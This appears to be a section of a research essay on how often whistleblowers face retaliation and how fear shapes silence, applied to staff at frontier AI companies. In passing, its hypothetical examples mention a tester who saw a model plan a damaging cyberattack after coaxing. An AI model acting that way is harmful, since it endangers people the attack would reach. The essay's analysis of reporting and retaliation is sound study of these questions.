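Research on the drug industry found the same percentage. *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010) reports interviews with 26 of the 42 whistleblowers in 17 fraud cases that drug manufacturers settled between 2001 and 2009. Of the 22 who had worked for the company they reported, 18 (82%) said it had pressured them in response to their complaints. At least eight described devastating financial consequences. One had lost two homes, his cars and his retirement savings. After the settlements, only two of the 22 still worked in the industry.

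None of the four outsiders in the study reported similar problems. Four people are too few to prove much, but their experience suggests that the employer's power over its staff did more damage than the strain of a long lawsuit. All 26 were on the winning side and received a median payment of $3 million after taxes and legal fees. People whose cases failed may have suffered as much and received nothing.

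A larger study found less alarming long-run outcomes. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examined lawsuits under the False Claims Act, the same law that the drug-industry whistleblowers used. It lets private people sue over fraud against the government and keep part of any money recovered. Employees alleged retaliation in 79% of cases and dismissal in more than a third. These figures are rates of allegations, because a lawsuit gives only one side's account.

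The researchers then used public records to track as many as 1,168 of these whistleblowers, comparing them with colleagues of the same sex and similar age who had held similar jobs. Over the next ten years, the whistleblowers' annual income was about 7 to 9% lower, or $5,500 to $6,500. Outcomes such as divorce did not differ meaningfully. Retaliation can therefore be common while the typical lasting loss is fairly modest. But Dey and colleagues measured income by the median in each person's neighbourhood, so they would miss a large pay cut if the person stayed in the same house.

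Of the 89 whistleblowers whose online career profiles could be found, about half had moved to a job at least as good as the old one, but 35% had changed industry to get their next job. For someone who has specialised in the safety of frontier models, changing industry could mean giving up that work.

### Why the rates diverge

| Study | People counted | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merit Systems Protection Board, 2010 survey | Identified reporters among US federal staff | Actual reprisal | 21.6% |
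| Same survey | Same group | Reprisal or threat by management | 36.2% |
| First Australian project | Public employees who formally reported | Bad treatment by managers or co-workers | 22% |
| Second Australian project | Whistleblowers in 46 organisations | Unfair treatment | 42% |
| Same project | Same group | Any negative repercussion | 81.6% |
| Beri and Baker | 30 well-known whistleblowers | Retaliation of any kind | 57–67% |
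| Dey and colleagues | Employees who sued over fraud | Retaliation alleged in the lawsuit | 79% |
| Dyck and colleagues | 17 named employees in large fraud cases | Dismissal, forced exit or reduced duties | 82% |
| Kesselheim and colleagues | 22 insiders in settled drug cases | Pressure from the company | 82% |

Rates vary partly because studies define retaliation differently. In one Australian project, the rate almost doubles when researchers count stress and isolation as well as unfair treatment. It matters just as much which group the percentage is based on. Whistleblower Network News' *Growing number of federal employees report an increase in discrimination* describes a rise in perceived reprisal among US federal staff from 8.1% in 2010 to 14.3% in 2016. These figures are lower than the others, but they appear to be percentages of all employees surveyed, most of whom had probably reported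 nothing.

Some of the difference is probably real. When federal employees in 2010 named the most serious wrongdoing they had seen, 39% chose waste in a badly managed programme, and fewer than 5% chose a danger to public health or safety. A complaint about waste may embarrass a manager, but the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied led to settlements of at least $3 million and could end executives' careers, which gave those executives more reason to retaliate.

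Surveys of current employees also miss most people whom employers have fired. In the Merit Systems Protection Board's 2010 survey, 8.9% of those who described a reprisal or threat said their agency had fired them. The Board called this result odd, because a dismissed employee could be in the sample only after getting the job back or finding another federal post. The survey therefore measures snubs and bad appraisals better than dismissals.

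Nearly all these figures depend on what whistleblowers say about their employers' motives. The Board warns that some respondents may have misread an ordinary decision that a manager explained badly. But it also questioned the offices of agency inspectors general, which receive such reports and presumably know something about how the cases turn out. It asked what they would tell someone they deeply cared about who was thinking of making a report. Many would encourage it, and most added a warning about the possible consequences, especially retaliation.

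### How publicity inflates the rate

Suppose 1,000 people report wrongdoing and 100 of them suffer retaliation, a true rate of 10%. Retaliation cases are more likely to become public, because a dismissal makes a better news story than a problem a manager fixed, and someone who has already lost a job has less reason to stay quiet. Suppose 20% of the retaliation cases become public, but only 1% of the others.

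The public then hears about 20 people who suffered retaliation and 9 of the 900 who didn't. A researcher who studies all 29 known cases will find retaliation in 20 of them, or 69%. That is almost seven times the true rate, even though every case is accurate and the researcher counted correctly.

This is close to what Beri and Baker found, but the real rate behind their sample need not be 10%. If 400 of the 1,000 had suffered retaliation, and 20% of those cases and 6% of the others became known, the public would know of 80 cases with retaliation and 36 without, so the rate among known cases would also be 69%. Very different true rates can produce the same rate among famous cases, and nobody knows how much more likely a case is to become famous when there is retaliation.

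Something similar probably happens with lawsuits. An employee who still has a good job and a friendly manager has less reason to sue, so court records will overrepresent people whose employers treated them badly. In AI, the disputed OpenAI dismissals became news because the company fired three people. If a researcher at another company raised the same concerns and her managers thanked her, it would not have made the news.

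### How silence lowers the rate

A random survey of people who reported wrongdoing would avoid the publicity problem but could still mislead, because the people in the greatest danger of retaliation may be the least likely to report.

Suppose 1,000 insiders have each seen a problem. 600 have fair-minded managers and face a 5% risk of retaliation if they report. The other 400 have vindictive managers and face a 50% risk. Most people have some idea which kind of manager they have, so half of the first group report, but only a tenth of the second group do.

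That makes 300 reporters from the safer group, of whom 15 suffer retaliation, and 40 from the more dangerous group, of whom 20 do. A perfect survey of all 340 reporters would find 35 cases, or about 10%. But if everyone had reported, 230 of the 1,000 would have suffered retaliation, or 23%. Among the 660 who stayed silent, the average risk was about 30%, roughly three times the rate in the survey.

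A company could therefore truthfully say that it rarely punishes people who raise concerns, even though many of its staff would be at real risk if they did. The rate would be low partly because those staff stay silent. This happens only if people can judge their own risk at least roughly. If both groups reported at the same rate, the survey would find the true average of 23%.

Publicity pushes the measured rates up and silence pushes them down, but the true rate could still be lower than the surveys suggest or higher than the famous cases suggest. Both kinds of study also depend on people recognising retaliation, and nobody has good estimates of how often they misjudge it.

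### No measured rate for AI organisations

No one appears to have measured how often retaliation follows a report at AI organisations, whether frontier developers or the evaluators, nonprofits and grantees around them. Beri and Baker wrote for officials who might design an AI whistleblower office, but their cases end in 2020 and they give no separate figure for AI. Wilson and colleagues quote an anonymous survey of AI employees, but it is evidence of what people expected, not of how often retaliation happened. Outsiders can't calculate a rate from the known dismissals either, because they don't know how many other employees raised similar concerns and kept their jobs.

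Any estimate for AI organisations has to come from another field, and the best source depends on what the employee reports and how. For an AI employee who tells her manager about a problem that somebody else caused, the surveys seem a better guide than the fraud cases. In the American federal survey, about one in five identified reporters described an actual reprisal. An employee who publicly accuses a frontier developer of hiding a danger in its main product is more like the named whistleblowers in the fraud cases. Even for her, the 80% figure from those cases may well be too high, given how they came to researchers' attention.

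Both comparisons are rough. Federal employees generally have more job security than people at private AI companies. Safety researchers also raise problems so often that the risk from any one report may be small even if the risk over several years is not. Survey designers would have to specify which of these risks they were measuring.

The survey would also need to include former employees, since current staff can't represent the people who were forced out, and to ask those who stayed silent what they had seen. With 100 people who had reported concerns and a true retaliation rate of 20%, chance alone could put the result about eight percentage points too high or too low. Few AI safety organisations are large enough to have that many, so a survey would probably have to combine many employers, and its average could hide the worst of them.

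## The difference between estimated risk and feared risk

An insider deciding whether to speak up can't look up her chance of retaliation, and the risk she acts on may be much higher or lower than the evidence supports.

Estimated risk is the probability and size of retaliation that the available evidence supports, which may differ from the true risk. The tester in the earlier example may have a manager who has already decided to get rid of anyone who complains, but if she can't find this out, her estimated risk is still low. Feared risk is the probability and size of retaliation she acts on, whether or not she has a number in mind. *Risk Perception and Affect* (2006), a psychology article, distinguishes instinctive reactions to danger from reasoned analysis of it, and feared risk can come from either.

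Feared risk also differs from how frightened a critic feels. A critic who is very worried but files a report anyway has acted as if the risk were low enough to bear.

### A rule for the decision

Whether the gap between the two risks changes anything depends on what else is at stake. An insider who weighs the consequences should report when

qB + M > pL + C

On the left, q is the chance that the report helps, and B is the value of that help to her. M is the value to her of having acted rightly, which she gets even if nothing changes. On the right, p is the chance of retaliation that reporting adds, L is the loss if it happens, and C is the burden she bears either way, such as a lawyer's fee and some bad months at work. If she has a 5% chance of losing her job this year anyway, and a 15% chance if she reports, p is 10%.

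Suppose that retaliation would cost the tester $2 million, about what Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk in his equity dispute with OpenAI. C is $50,000, and the left side comes to $400,000. Putting a price on a clear conscience is artificial, but the figure is only the most she would give up for the chance to help and the knowledge that she had done the right thing.

She breaks even when p times $2 million equals $350,000, which is at p = 17.5%. If she estimates the risk at 10%, reporting costs her $250,000 on average, and she reports. If she feels as though the risk were 50%, the cost seems to be $1.05 million, and she stays silent. The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. With only $500,000 to lose, she would break even at 70%, so she would report even if the risk felt like 50%.

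Retaliation can usually take several forms, each with its own probability and loss, so pL is a sum. She might face a 20% chance of a stalled promotion that costs her $100,000, a 5% chance of a dismissal that costs $600,000, and a 1% chance of losing the whole $2 million. The expected losses are $20,000, $30,000 and $20,000, which total $70,000. If she thinks only about the worst outcome and feels as though it has a 10% chance, she acts as if her expected loss were $200,000.

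An observer can infer from her silence that she fears a risk above 17.5% only if they know every other term in the calculation. She may have less to lose than they suppose and be staying silent because she doubts that the report would help.

The rule is also better as a standard than as a description of what people do. *Silenced by Fear* (Kish-Gephart, Detert and colleagues, 2009) argues that weighing costs against benefits explains only part of workplace silence. It says the type of silence depends on how intense the fear is and how long the person has to respond, and that some silence is habit. A tester whose vice president asks her in a meeting whether everyone is happy with the safety report has about two seconds to answer, and she could reach a different answer from the same information if she had a weekend to think.

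### Caution that isn't a mistake

The calculation so far treats every dollar as worth the same to her, which is wrong for most people when the sums are this large. Losing $2 million hurts someone far more if it is nearly everything she has. Economists call the resulting caution risk aversion, and it doesn't depend on misjudging the probabilities.

A common way to model it is logarithmic utility, under which equal percentage changes in wealth matter equally. Suppose the tester has $2.2 million, of which $2 million is equity that she could lose. With a 10% chance of ending up with $200,000 and a 90% chance of keeping everything, her position is as good as having

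2.2^0.9 × 0.2^0.1 ≈ 1.731

million dollars for certain. The gamble is therefore as bad for her as a certain loss of about $469,000, although the average loss is only $200,000. Adding the $50,000 brings the cost to $519,000, which is more than the $400,000 that reporting is worth to her. She should stay silent at a risk of 10%, the same risk at which the simpler calculation told her to report. Her break-even point has fallen from 17.5% to about 7%.

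A colleague with $10 million, facing the same 10% chance of losing $2 million, would find it as bad as losing about $221,000 for certain, and should report. The two people agree about the risk, and neither has miscalculated.

The result depends on what counts as wealth. If the tester can rely on another $3 million in future earnings that no employer could take away, the gamble costs her only about $246,000, and she should report after all. A well-known researcher with offers from several companies may be in that position, but someone who could no longer find work in AI safety is not. Logarithmic utility is also only a convention, and real people may be more or less cautious than it assumes.

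Dread can also be a legitimate cost. Sunstein (2002) notes in *Probability Neglect* that people may refuse to fly because they expect to be anxious on the plane, even if they accept that a crash is very unlikely. The tester may know that she would spend six months dreading every calendar invitation. If she would pay $200,000 to avoid those months, C rises to $250,000, and her break-even p falls to 7.5% even without risk aversion.

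Seeing how someone responds to a change in probability helps to tell caution from error. Sunstein's example is someone who pays $100 to remove a 1 in 1,000 risk of losing $900. That could be strong risk aversion. But if the same person would also pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of the same loss, that is an error, because removing a risk a hundred times smaller should be worth much less. Similarly, a cautious tester who stays silent when the risk of retaliation is 10% should report when it is 2%. If good evidence that the risk is 2% leaves her just as unwilling to report, risk aversion doesn't explain her silence.

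### What pushes fear away from the evidence

Insiders learn about retaliation mostly from cases they have heard of, and people tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind (the availability heuristic). *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) describes a related effect that doesn't depend on judgements of frequency. People who know someone who has been in a flood or an earthquake are much more likely to buy insurance, and the effect remains after researchers control for how likely those people think another disaster is. OpenAI's staff knew the three researchers whom the company fired in October 2026. Some of them probably now find dismissal easier to picture, however likely they think it is.

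A vivid case can also be good evidence, and then it should change people's minds. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 20% chance that her managers are vindictive, which would make the risk of retaliation for reporting 50%, and an 80% chance that they are fair, which would make it 5%. Her estimated risk is 14%, so by the simple rule she would report. The company then fires three critics. If she thinks vindictive managers are four times as likely as fair ones to fire them, the chance that hers are vindictive rises to 50%, and her estimated risk rises to 27.5%. She now stays silent, and she is not making a mistake. If she instead largely believes the company's explanation for the firings, and thinks vindictive managers are only 1.2 times as likely to have made them, her estimate rises to about 15%, and she would still report.

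How much the OpenAI firings should frighten the remaining staff depends on why the company fired those people, which outsiders can't determine. Staff may still learn something from a case that nobody can prove. Sayidali and colleagues write that the difficulty of proving retaliation in Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal is "its own message to everyone still inside the company". That seems right, because staff can infer that they might have no remedy even if the company did retaliate.

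Fear can also make people nearly indifferent to probability. Both Sunstein and Loewenstein et al. describe an experiment in which participants said how much they would pay to avoid taking part in a study with some chance of a bad outcome. The median answer was $1 for a 1% chance of losing $20 and $18 for a 99% chance. For a painful but harmless electric shock, the medians were $7 and $10, so the payment rose by less than half when the probability rose 99-fold. In other experiments, volunteers waited through a countdown to a possible real shock. Their heart rate and sweating rose with the strength of the shock they expected, but were much the same whatever its probability, unless the experimenter told them there was no chance of a shock.

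Losing a job in front of colleagues is probably more like the shock than like losing $20. If so, a tester might react to a 2% risk of it much as they would to a 40% risk. But nobody seems to have run the experiment with workplace retaliation, and the payments in the shock study were hypothetical.

The evidence that emotion causes people to neglect probability is also weaker than the shock result suggests. Sunstein asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. With a plain description of the cancer, a tenfold higher risk raised the average answer from $71 to $194. With a gruesome description, it rose from $133 to $241, a smaller percentage increase, as he had predicted. But the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. Both groups would pay only two or three times as much to remove ten times the risk, so much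 of the insensitivity to probability was present even without the gruesome details.

People's decisions can also change with the probability of a harm when their worry does not. Loewenstein and colleagues report a study in which people named the most they would pay for risky investments. The prices changed with the probability of a loss, but the participants' reported worry hardly did. Similarly, an insider could be as frightened by a 5% chance of retaliation as by a 30% chance and still make different decisions. Interviews in which staff describe their fear therefore show less about feared risk than they seem to.

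Reassurance may not help much. Sunstein cites research in which people became more concerned about an unlikely danger after discussing it, even when most of what they heard was credible assurance that the risk was tiny. OpenAI's internal memo denying that it fires people for raising concerns might therefore have worried some of its readers. People also value removing a risk entirely far more than reducing it. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a survey in which respondents would pay considerably more to cut the risk of poisoning from insect spray from 5 in 10,000 to zero than from 15 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, although the second change prevents twice as many poisonings. An employer can reduce the risk of retaliation but can't credibly promise to eliminate it.

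Many people stay silent without picturing a punishment, because they follow a rule about speaking to superiors that they stopped examining long ago. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, used interviews at a large corporation and then surveys to identify five such rules. People believe that whoever built a process will take offence at criticism of it, that they shouldn't speak without solid data or a solution, that they shouldn't raise a problem in front of their boss's boss, that the boss should hear bad news privately first, and that pointing out problems hurts careers. The more strongly people held these beliefs, the more they kept to themselves at work, even after the researchers accounted for other known causes of silence.

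Each rule is sensible some of the time. But the early signs of danger in safety testing are often ambiguous, and a tester who thinks she needs solid data will wait for it while the company releases the model. She may not feel afraid at all. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson's observation that people who are unwilling to speak up don't always experience "intense, discrete fear". Edmondson's article in HR Magazine, *The importance of psychological safety*, describes an unspoken logic in which "safe is better than sorry", and adds that staff hold back even suggestions for improving how work gets done, which few employers would punish.

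Fear can also be too low. Sunstein says people tend to be unrealistically optimistic and often treat a risk below some threshold as if it were zero. In one study he cites, participants learned that the chance of dying on any one car trip was 0.00000025, and 90% said they wouldn't wear a seat belt. Safety researchers face a similar problem because they raise concerns constantly, and the risk adds up even if no single complaint seems dangerous. If each complaint carries a 1% risk of retaliation, a researcher who makes 50 in a career has about a 40% chance of facing it at least once.

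Trust in the employer also lowers critics' estimates of the risk of retaliation. People play down risks that would be uncomfortable to admit, and a researcher who joined a company because she believes in its mission, and has most of her savings in its shares, has strong motives to think its leaders are decent. Her trust may be justified, but it would feel much the same to her if it weren't.

### Four ways that threat and fear can combine

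Suppose the tester faces a real 40% chance of retaliation and fears exactly that. On her original figures, without risk aversion, reporting would cost her $850,000 on average against a benefit of $400,000, so she stays silent. Her judgement is sound, and encouragement from colleagues would not improve it. Someone who urges her to be braver is asking her to sacrifice a net $450,000 for other people's benefit, which may be fair if lives are at stake. Only a lower risk or a smaller loss would make reporting worth it to her.

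Her silence may not keep her safe, though. In *Suffering in Silence*, Kiewitz, Restubog and colleagues (2016) tested whether employees who feel abused by a supervisor become afraid, keep quiet to protect themselves and then suffer more abuse. They report that the results of their three studies fitted this pattern. If a manager is likely to mistreat her whatever she does, reporting adds only part of the total risk she faces, and she may be counting harm that silence wouldn't prevent as a risk of reporting.

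Suppose the risk of retaliation is still 40%, but she trusts her managers and acts as if it were 5%. Reporting seems to cost her $150,000, so she goes ahead. On average, reporting leaves her worse off, but the public gets a warning that a better-informed person would have withheld. Tomek Korbak, who had criticised OpenAI openly, may have been in this position if, as he believes, the company punished him for his contact with METR. Anyone who advises insiders faces an awkward choice, because telling them the true risk would protect them, but the public would lose their reports. Leaving them ignorant would still be wrong, and the ignorance wouldn't last, because insiders will see what happens to colleagues who report.

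The fear can also be much greater than the risk. Suppose the true risk is 2% and she acts on 50%. She stays silent when reporting would have cost her only $90,000 on average, so by her own values she gives up $310,000. From outside, this looks the same as justified fear, because in both cases nobody reports and the company punishes nobody. The fear can last for years, because people who never speak up don't find out that the risk was low. Knoll, Neves and colleagues write in *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate* that once people have acquired rules like the five above, they no longer deliberately test them.

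An organisation could check whether its silent critics have good reason to fear retaliation by looking at what happened to the few people who reported similar concerns. If those people are still there and doing well, it could ask their permission to tell others. An organisation with a bad record is unlikely to share these outcomes, so a refusal to publish even anonymous figures would be some evidence that the fear is reasonable.

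Staff can make a threat of retaliation real just by believing in it. Suppose six people ran a test that their company left out of its safety report. The company would fire one or two complainers, but it couldn't test its models if it lost the whole team, so it would leave any group of four or more alone. If each tester expects the other five to stay silent, each is right to think that she would lose her job by speaking up. All six stay silent, and the company never has to threaten anyone. If each instead expects the others to speak, all six can report safely, even though the managers are the same.

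Once five people have reported, a sixth report adds little, so the last tester has little reason to join just to help. She will still report if doing the right thing is worth more to her than the $50,000 it costs. If too many testers leave the job to the others, the group shrinks below four and becomes vulnerable again.

Private reassurance can't solve this problem. Telling one tester that the company would never dare to fire all six helps only if she knows that the others have also heard this and will act on it. A joint letter with signatures that everyone can see works better, particularly if nobody sends it until enough people have signed. Hundreds of OpenAI employees signed the July 2026 petition for slowing frontier development, which made each signature much less conspicuous than one tester's complaint.

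Real workplaces seldom have such a clear threshold, but expectations about speaking up seem to be shared. Knoll and colleagues surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams and 67 organisations about the five rules. About a fifth of the variation in how strongly people believed in the rules lay between organisations, and the beliefs were weaker in teams whose members saw their manager as open to criticism. Teams with stronger beliefs also reported more silence. Because the survey relied entirely on self-reports, it can't show whether closed managers create the beliefs or the beliefs make managers seem closed. It also didn't measure retaliation, so it can't show whether teams that shared the beliefs were right about the risk.

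### Do insiders exaggerate the danger?

Many people suspect that internal critics are more frightened than they need to be. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Retaliation follows only a minority of ordinary reports.
2. Insiders act as if it were much more likely than that.
3. Known errors of judgement, such as a focus on vivid cases and the neglect of probability, explain the difference.
4. Insiders who corrected those errors would therefore report more.

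Surveys of ordinary employees support the claim that only a minority suffer retaliation, if stress and isolation are not counted as retaliation. But those rates leave out anyone who kept quiet because the danger was obvious, and the surveys may not measure what people fear most. According to HR Magazine's summary, *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003) found in interviews with 40 employees that the two most common reasons for silence were fear of a negative label and fear of damaging relationships at work. An insider can be right that a complaint will give her a reputation as difficult, but a survey question about reprisals would not capture that harm.

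Showing that insiders act on an inflated risk is harder still. Silence alone doesn't establish it, because with $2.2 million of wealth and logarithmic utility, the tester stays silent at any risk above about 7%, which is below most of the measured rates. An insider who says she is afraid hasn't given a probability, and worry varies little with probability. No survey appears to have asked AI company staff to put a number on the risk, or to have compared their answers with what later happened at the same companies.

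The errors of judgement are real, but most of the evidence for them comes from shocks, poisons and disasters, about which participants had no special knowledge. An insider has worked with her manager for months and has seen how he takes bad news. Sunstein himself says that large differences in probability often do change behaviour, though less than standard theory predicts, and that people pay more attention to probability when they can see the harm in neglecting it. A safety researcher who cares about a suppressed test result sees that harm clearly. And since optimism and trust reduce fear, we can't tell from the psychology alone whether the average insider fears too much or too little.

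Even an insider who does overestimate the risk might not report after correcting her mistake. If her feared risk falls from 50% to 10%, she will still stay silent if she is cautious enough. She may also have no reliable estimate to replace her first one. Sunstein allows that people who can't assign probabilities at all might do well to focus on the worst case, and staff at AI companies are close to that situation. But focusing on the worst case doesn't always favour silence. For a tester who has seen a model plan a damaging cyberattack, the worst result of saying nothing may be an attack she could have prevented.

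The argument is most convincing for small matters. Someone who won't mention a flaw in a test to a manager who has thanked three colleagues for similar comments probably has very little to fear, and her silence could do serious harm. The argument is much less convincing for someone considering a public accusation against a frontier developer. She could lose a lot, and she has few comparable cases to learn from. The best known of them ended in dismissals that the two sides still explain differently.

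## Whether fear is what stops people reporting

An insider who learns that she has overestimated the risk of retaliation may still say nothing, because people also keep quiet for reasons that have little to do with punishment. Stronger protection for critics should bring many more warnings if fear explains most of the silence in AI companies, but protection alone will bring few extra ones if most silent staff think nobody would act on a report.

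### Other reasons to stay silent

The tester who noticed the missing test might keep quiet even if she faced no threat. She may think reporting it would be futile, because the executives who left the test out already know about it and no regulator can make them publish it. She may feel loyal to the company, or not want to get the colleagues who wrote the safety report into trouble. She may doubt the facts, since a model that planned a cyberattack after a lot of coaxing might have failed to carry it out. Or she may expect one of the other five people who ran the test to speak up.

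The belief that reporting would achieve nothing is probably the most serious alternative to fear as an explanation for silence in AI, where it is often unclear which law a company has broken or which official could act. In Beri and Baker's 30 famous cases, doubt that anyone would act was almost as common as fear of retaliation. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, give both as reasons for reluctance and add that employees often don't know that regulators run whistleblowing programmes. They note that regulators increasingly issue press releases to address these problems. A press release about a successful tip could persuade an employee that reporting works, even if her employer is just as likely to retaliate as before.

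Some people stay silent because they doubt their evidence rather than because they are afraid, and outsiders shouldn't always want to remove that doubt. A tester who says nothing because the test was probably flawed may be right to do so. But fear also gives people a motive to keep looking for better proof, so some of what they call doubt may be fear.

Waiting for a colleague can produce silence even when everyone cares about the problem and nobody is very afraid. Suppose that each of the six testers would value a report at $400,000, whoever makes it, and that making it costs $50,000. A tester who was the only witness would report. With five colleagues, she would rather one of them did it. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. If the six think alike and can't coordinate, each will stay silent with some probability s at which reporting and waiting are equally attractive. Reporting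 leaves her $350,000 better off for certain. Waiting leaves her $400,000 better off unless all five others stay silent, so

400,000 × (1 − s⁵) = 350,000

This gives an s of about 0.66, and the chance that all six stay silent is s⁶, or about 8%. If fear of retaliation raises the cost of reporting to $250,000, s rises to 0.91 and the chance that nobody reports rises to 57%, even though each tester would still report if she were the only witness. If asked afterwards, all six might honestly say they had expected someone else to report.

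Fear's share of the silence is hard to measure because some people have more than one reason to keep quiet. Suppose 100 insiders have each kept quiet about a problem. Thirty were stopped only by fear, 30 only by the belief that reporting would be futile, and 40 had both reasons, either of which would have been enough. If a researcher asks why they said nothing, 70 will mention fear. But if the company removes all risk of retaliation, only 30 will report, because the other 40 who were afraid still think reporting is futile. All 100 would report if both obstacles were removed. Fear therefore accounts for 70% of the silence by one definition and 30% by another, and surveys tend to measure the first while experiments tend to measure the second.

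### What separates reporters from silent witnesses

Much of the research compares people's attitudes with whether they have reported wrongdoing, or whether they say they would. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples, covering 18,781 people. It found that features of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more strongly related to intending to report than to actually reporting.

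Fear may affect what people do less than what they say they would do, which is a reason to distrust studies in which frightened people say they would stay silent. Some of the difference may come from the method, though. Someone who describes her fears and intentions in the same sitting tends to give consistent answers, whereas whether she actually reports also depends on who her manager is and what she can prove. In *Intention without action*, Oelrich (2021) complains that scholars keep repeating that intentions don't predict behaviour, with little new evidence since the 2005 analysis.

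The best large comparison of actual behaviour uses the Merit Systems Protection Board's 2010 survey of federal employees. In *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019) compared two groups of respondents who had seen illegal or wasteful activity: 1,764 who had reported it to someone with authority and 1,312 who had told nobody. They grouped the survey's questions about attitudes and working conditions into 14 factors, then estimated how each was related to reporting when the other 13 stayed the same.

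Fear of reprisal made no detectable difference to whether people reported wrongdoing. Each extra point on a four-point scale of fear was associated with 0.4% higher odds of having reported, with a margin of error from about 10% lower to 11% higher. Doubts about whether the wrongdoing was serious or proven were associated with 17% lower odds per point, and loyalty with 12% lower odds. Concern for people outside the organisation had the strongest relationship, with 32% higher odds. The same fear scale did predict whether people said they would report in future, which fits the gap between intended and actual reporting that Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found.

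The factors overlap, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that less fear would mean more reports. Dungan and colleagues measured loyalty partly by asking whether people worried that reporting would damage their relationships with co-workers or make them look disloyal. Both are reasonable fears, and the second resembles the negative label that employees in an earlier interview study said they feared. Dungan and colleagues also found that people who attached more importance to anonymity and protection from reprisal were less likely to have reported, with 15% lower odds per point. A statistical model that holds all these worries constant leaves little for the factor called fear to explain.

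Another problem is that employees described their fear after they had decided whether to report, sometimes many months later. Someone who reported without fear and then lost a promotion might now be very worried, while someone whose manager thanked her might worry less than before. If enough reporters had bad experiences, the fear they developed afterwards would hide a real effect of fear on reporting.

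The margin of error is also consistent with a moderate effect. At its lower end, someone at the top of the fear scale would have about 28% lower odds of reporting than someone at the bottom. None of the 14 factors measured futility or the expectation that a colleague would speak, so we can't use the study to compare fear with either.

Dungan and colleagues also asked 150 American workers what would predict whether someone at their organisation blew the whistle. The workers rated fear of reprisal, protection from it and the fairness of the organisation highest, and ranked loyalty eleventh of 14 factors. Yet only loyalty and concern for others predicted the workers' own stated willingness to report. The study could easily have missed a small effect of fear, because it had so few participants and asked only one question per factor. Still, AI staff who see colleagues keeping quiet might assume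 too quickly that those colleagues are afraid, and become more afraid themselves.

*The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) reports five studies of how people weigh fairness against loyalty. When the researchers encouraged participants in an online marketplace to value fairness more than loyalty, more of them reported unethical behaviour there. This suggests that moral priorities can change reporting even when the threat of punishment stays the same. However, Dungan and colleagues cite another experiment in which reminding people of their loyalty to a group made them more willing to report misconduct. A researcher who joined an AI company for its safety mission might see a complaint as the loyal thing to do.

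### What happens when dismissal costs less

To test whether fear causes silence, researchers would ideally vary the threat of retaliation and keep everything else the same. They can't ethically threaten randomly chosen employees with dismissal, but American states have reduced the financial harm of dismissal by raising unemployment benefits.

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, studied the effect of large increases in unemployment benefits. A worker who expects to be fired for complaining has less to lose (L) when the benefit is higher, even if the chance of being fired (p) stays the same. They found that employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator after benefits rose. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, which suggests that many of the extra complaints had merit.

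The effect came mainly from companies where retaliation was more likely, judging by their poor employee relations and weak internal controls and monitoring. If higher benefits encouraged complaints in some other way, for instance by making workers more willing to quarrel with any employer, the effect should also appear at well-run companies.

An earlier version of the study, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimates that a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would raise the number of complaints by 36.9%. If so, the risk of dismissal was suppressing about 27% of the complaints workers would otherwise have filed. The researchers left the figure out of the published article's abstract. It is also an extrapolation, because no state had eliminated the harm of dismissal.

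This is the strongest evidence that the threat of retaliation keeps people quiet, but it comes from a setting quite unlike AI. Complaints about unsafe workplaces go to a regulator with a clear job, and workers who file them usually needn't reveal trade secrets. Unemployment benefits, which replace part of a wage for a limited period, would hardly matter to someone with $2 million of equity at stake, although a law or contract that protected the equity might. The study also can't show whether workers overestimated the risk of retaliation, because someone who judged it accurately would also complain more when she stood to lose less income.

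In *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022) found that injuries fell substantially in states that forbade employers to fire workers for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury. This is consistent with workers becoming more willing to complain. But the researchers measured injuries rather than complaints, and employers may instead have improved safety because injured workers could now claim compensation without losing their jobs.

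People also report more when they have more to gain from it. Dey and colleagues studied appeals-court decisions that increased the payments whistleblowers could expect under the False Claims Act, and found that the number of lawsuits rose. The extra whistleblowers may have been just as afraid of their employers as before, but had more reason to accept the risk. So when reducing the harm of dismissal persuades people to report, we can't conclude that fear was the only thing stopping them. A larger reward, or a regulator more likely to act, might have persuaded some of the same people.

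### What staff at AI companies expect

The best-known evidence from AI companies comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders with concerns. It interviewed current and former staff of frontier developers. One, quoted earlier, expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Another knew little about the company's whistleblowing procedures and felt uncomfortable asking about them. The Initiative also says staff suspect a report would either achieve nothing or make their working lives harder.

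These answers are consistent with people having more than one reason to stay silent. They also suggest that a rule against dismissal would address only part of the fear. An employee who expects duller projects and fewer invitations to meetings won't feel much safer just because her company can't legally fire her. The safety-complaint research doesn't measure this kind of fear, since unemployment benefits don't help someone who keeps her job but loses influence.

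The interviewees may be right, but the interviews can't show how common such expectations are. The Initiative has not said how many people it spoke to, and insiders who agree to talk to a whistleblower charity are probably more worried about retaliation than their colleagues. It was also using the interviews to support a campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies.

A survey could provide better evidence. The Initiative (AIWI) designed one with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. Any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta can take part. Its questions cover topics including barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels people know about. AIWI has promised a report, but by late November 2026 it did not appear to have published any results or said how many people had answered.

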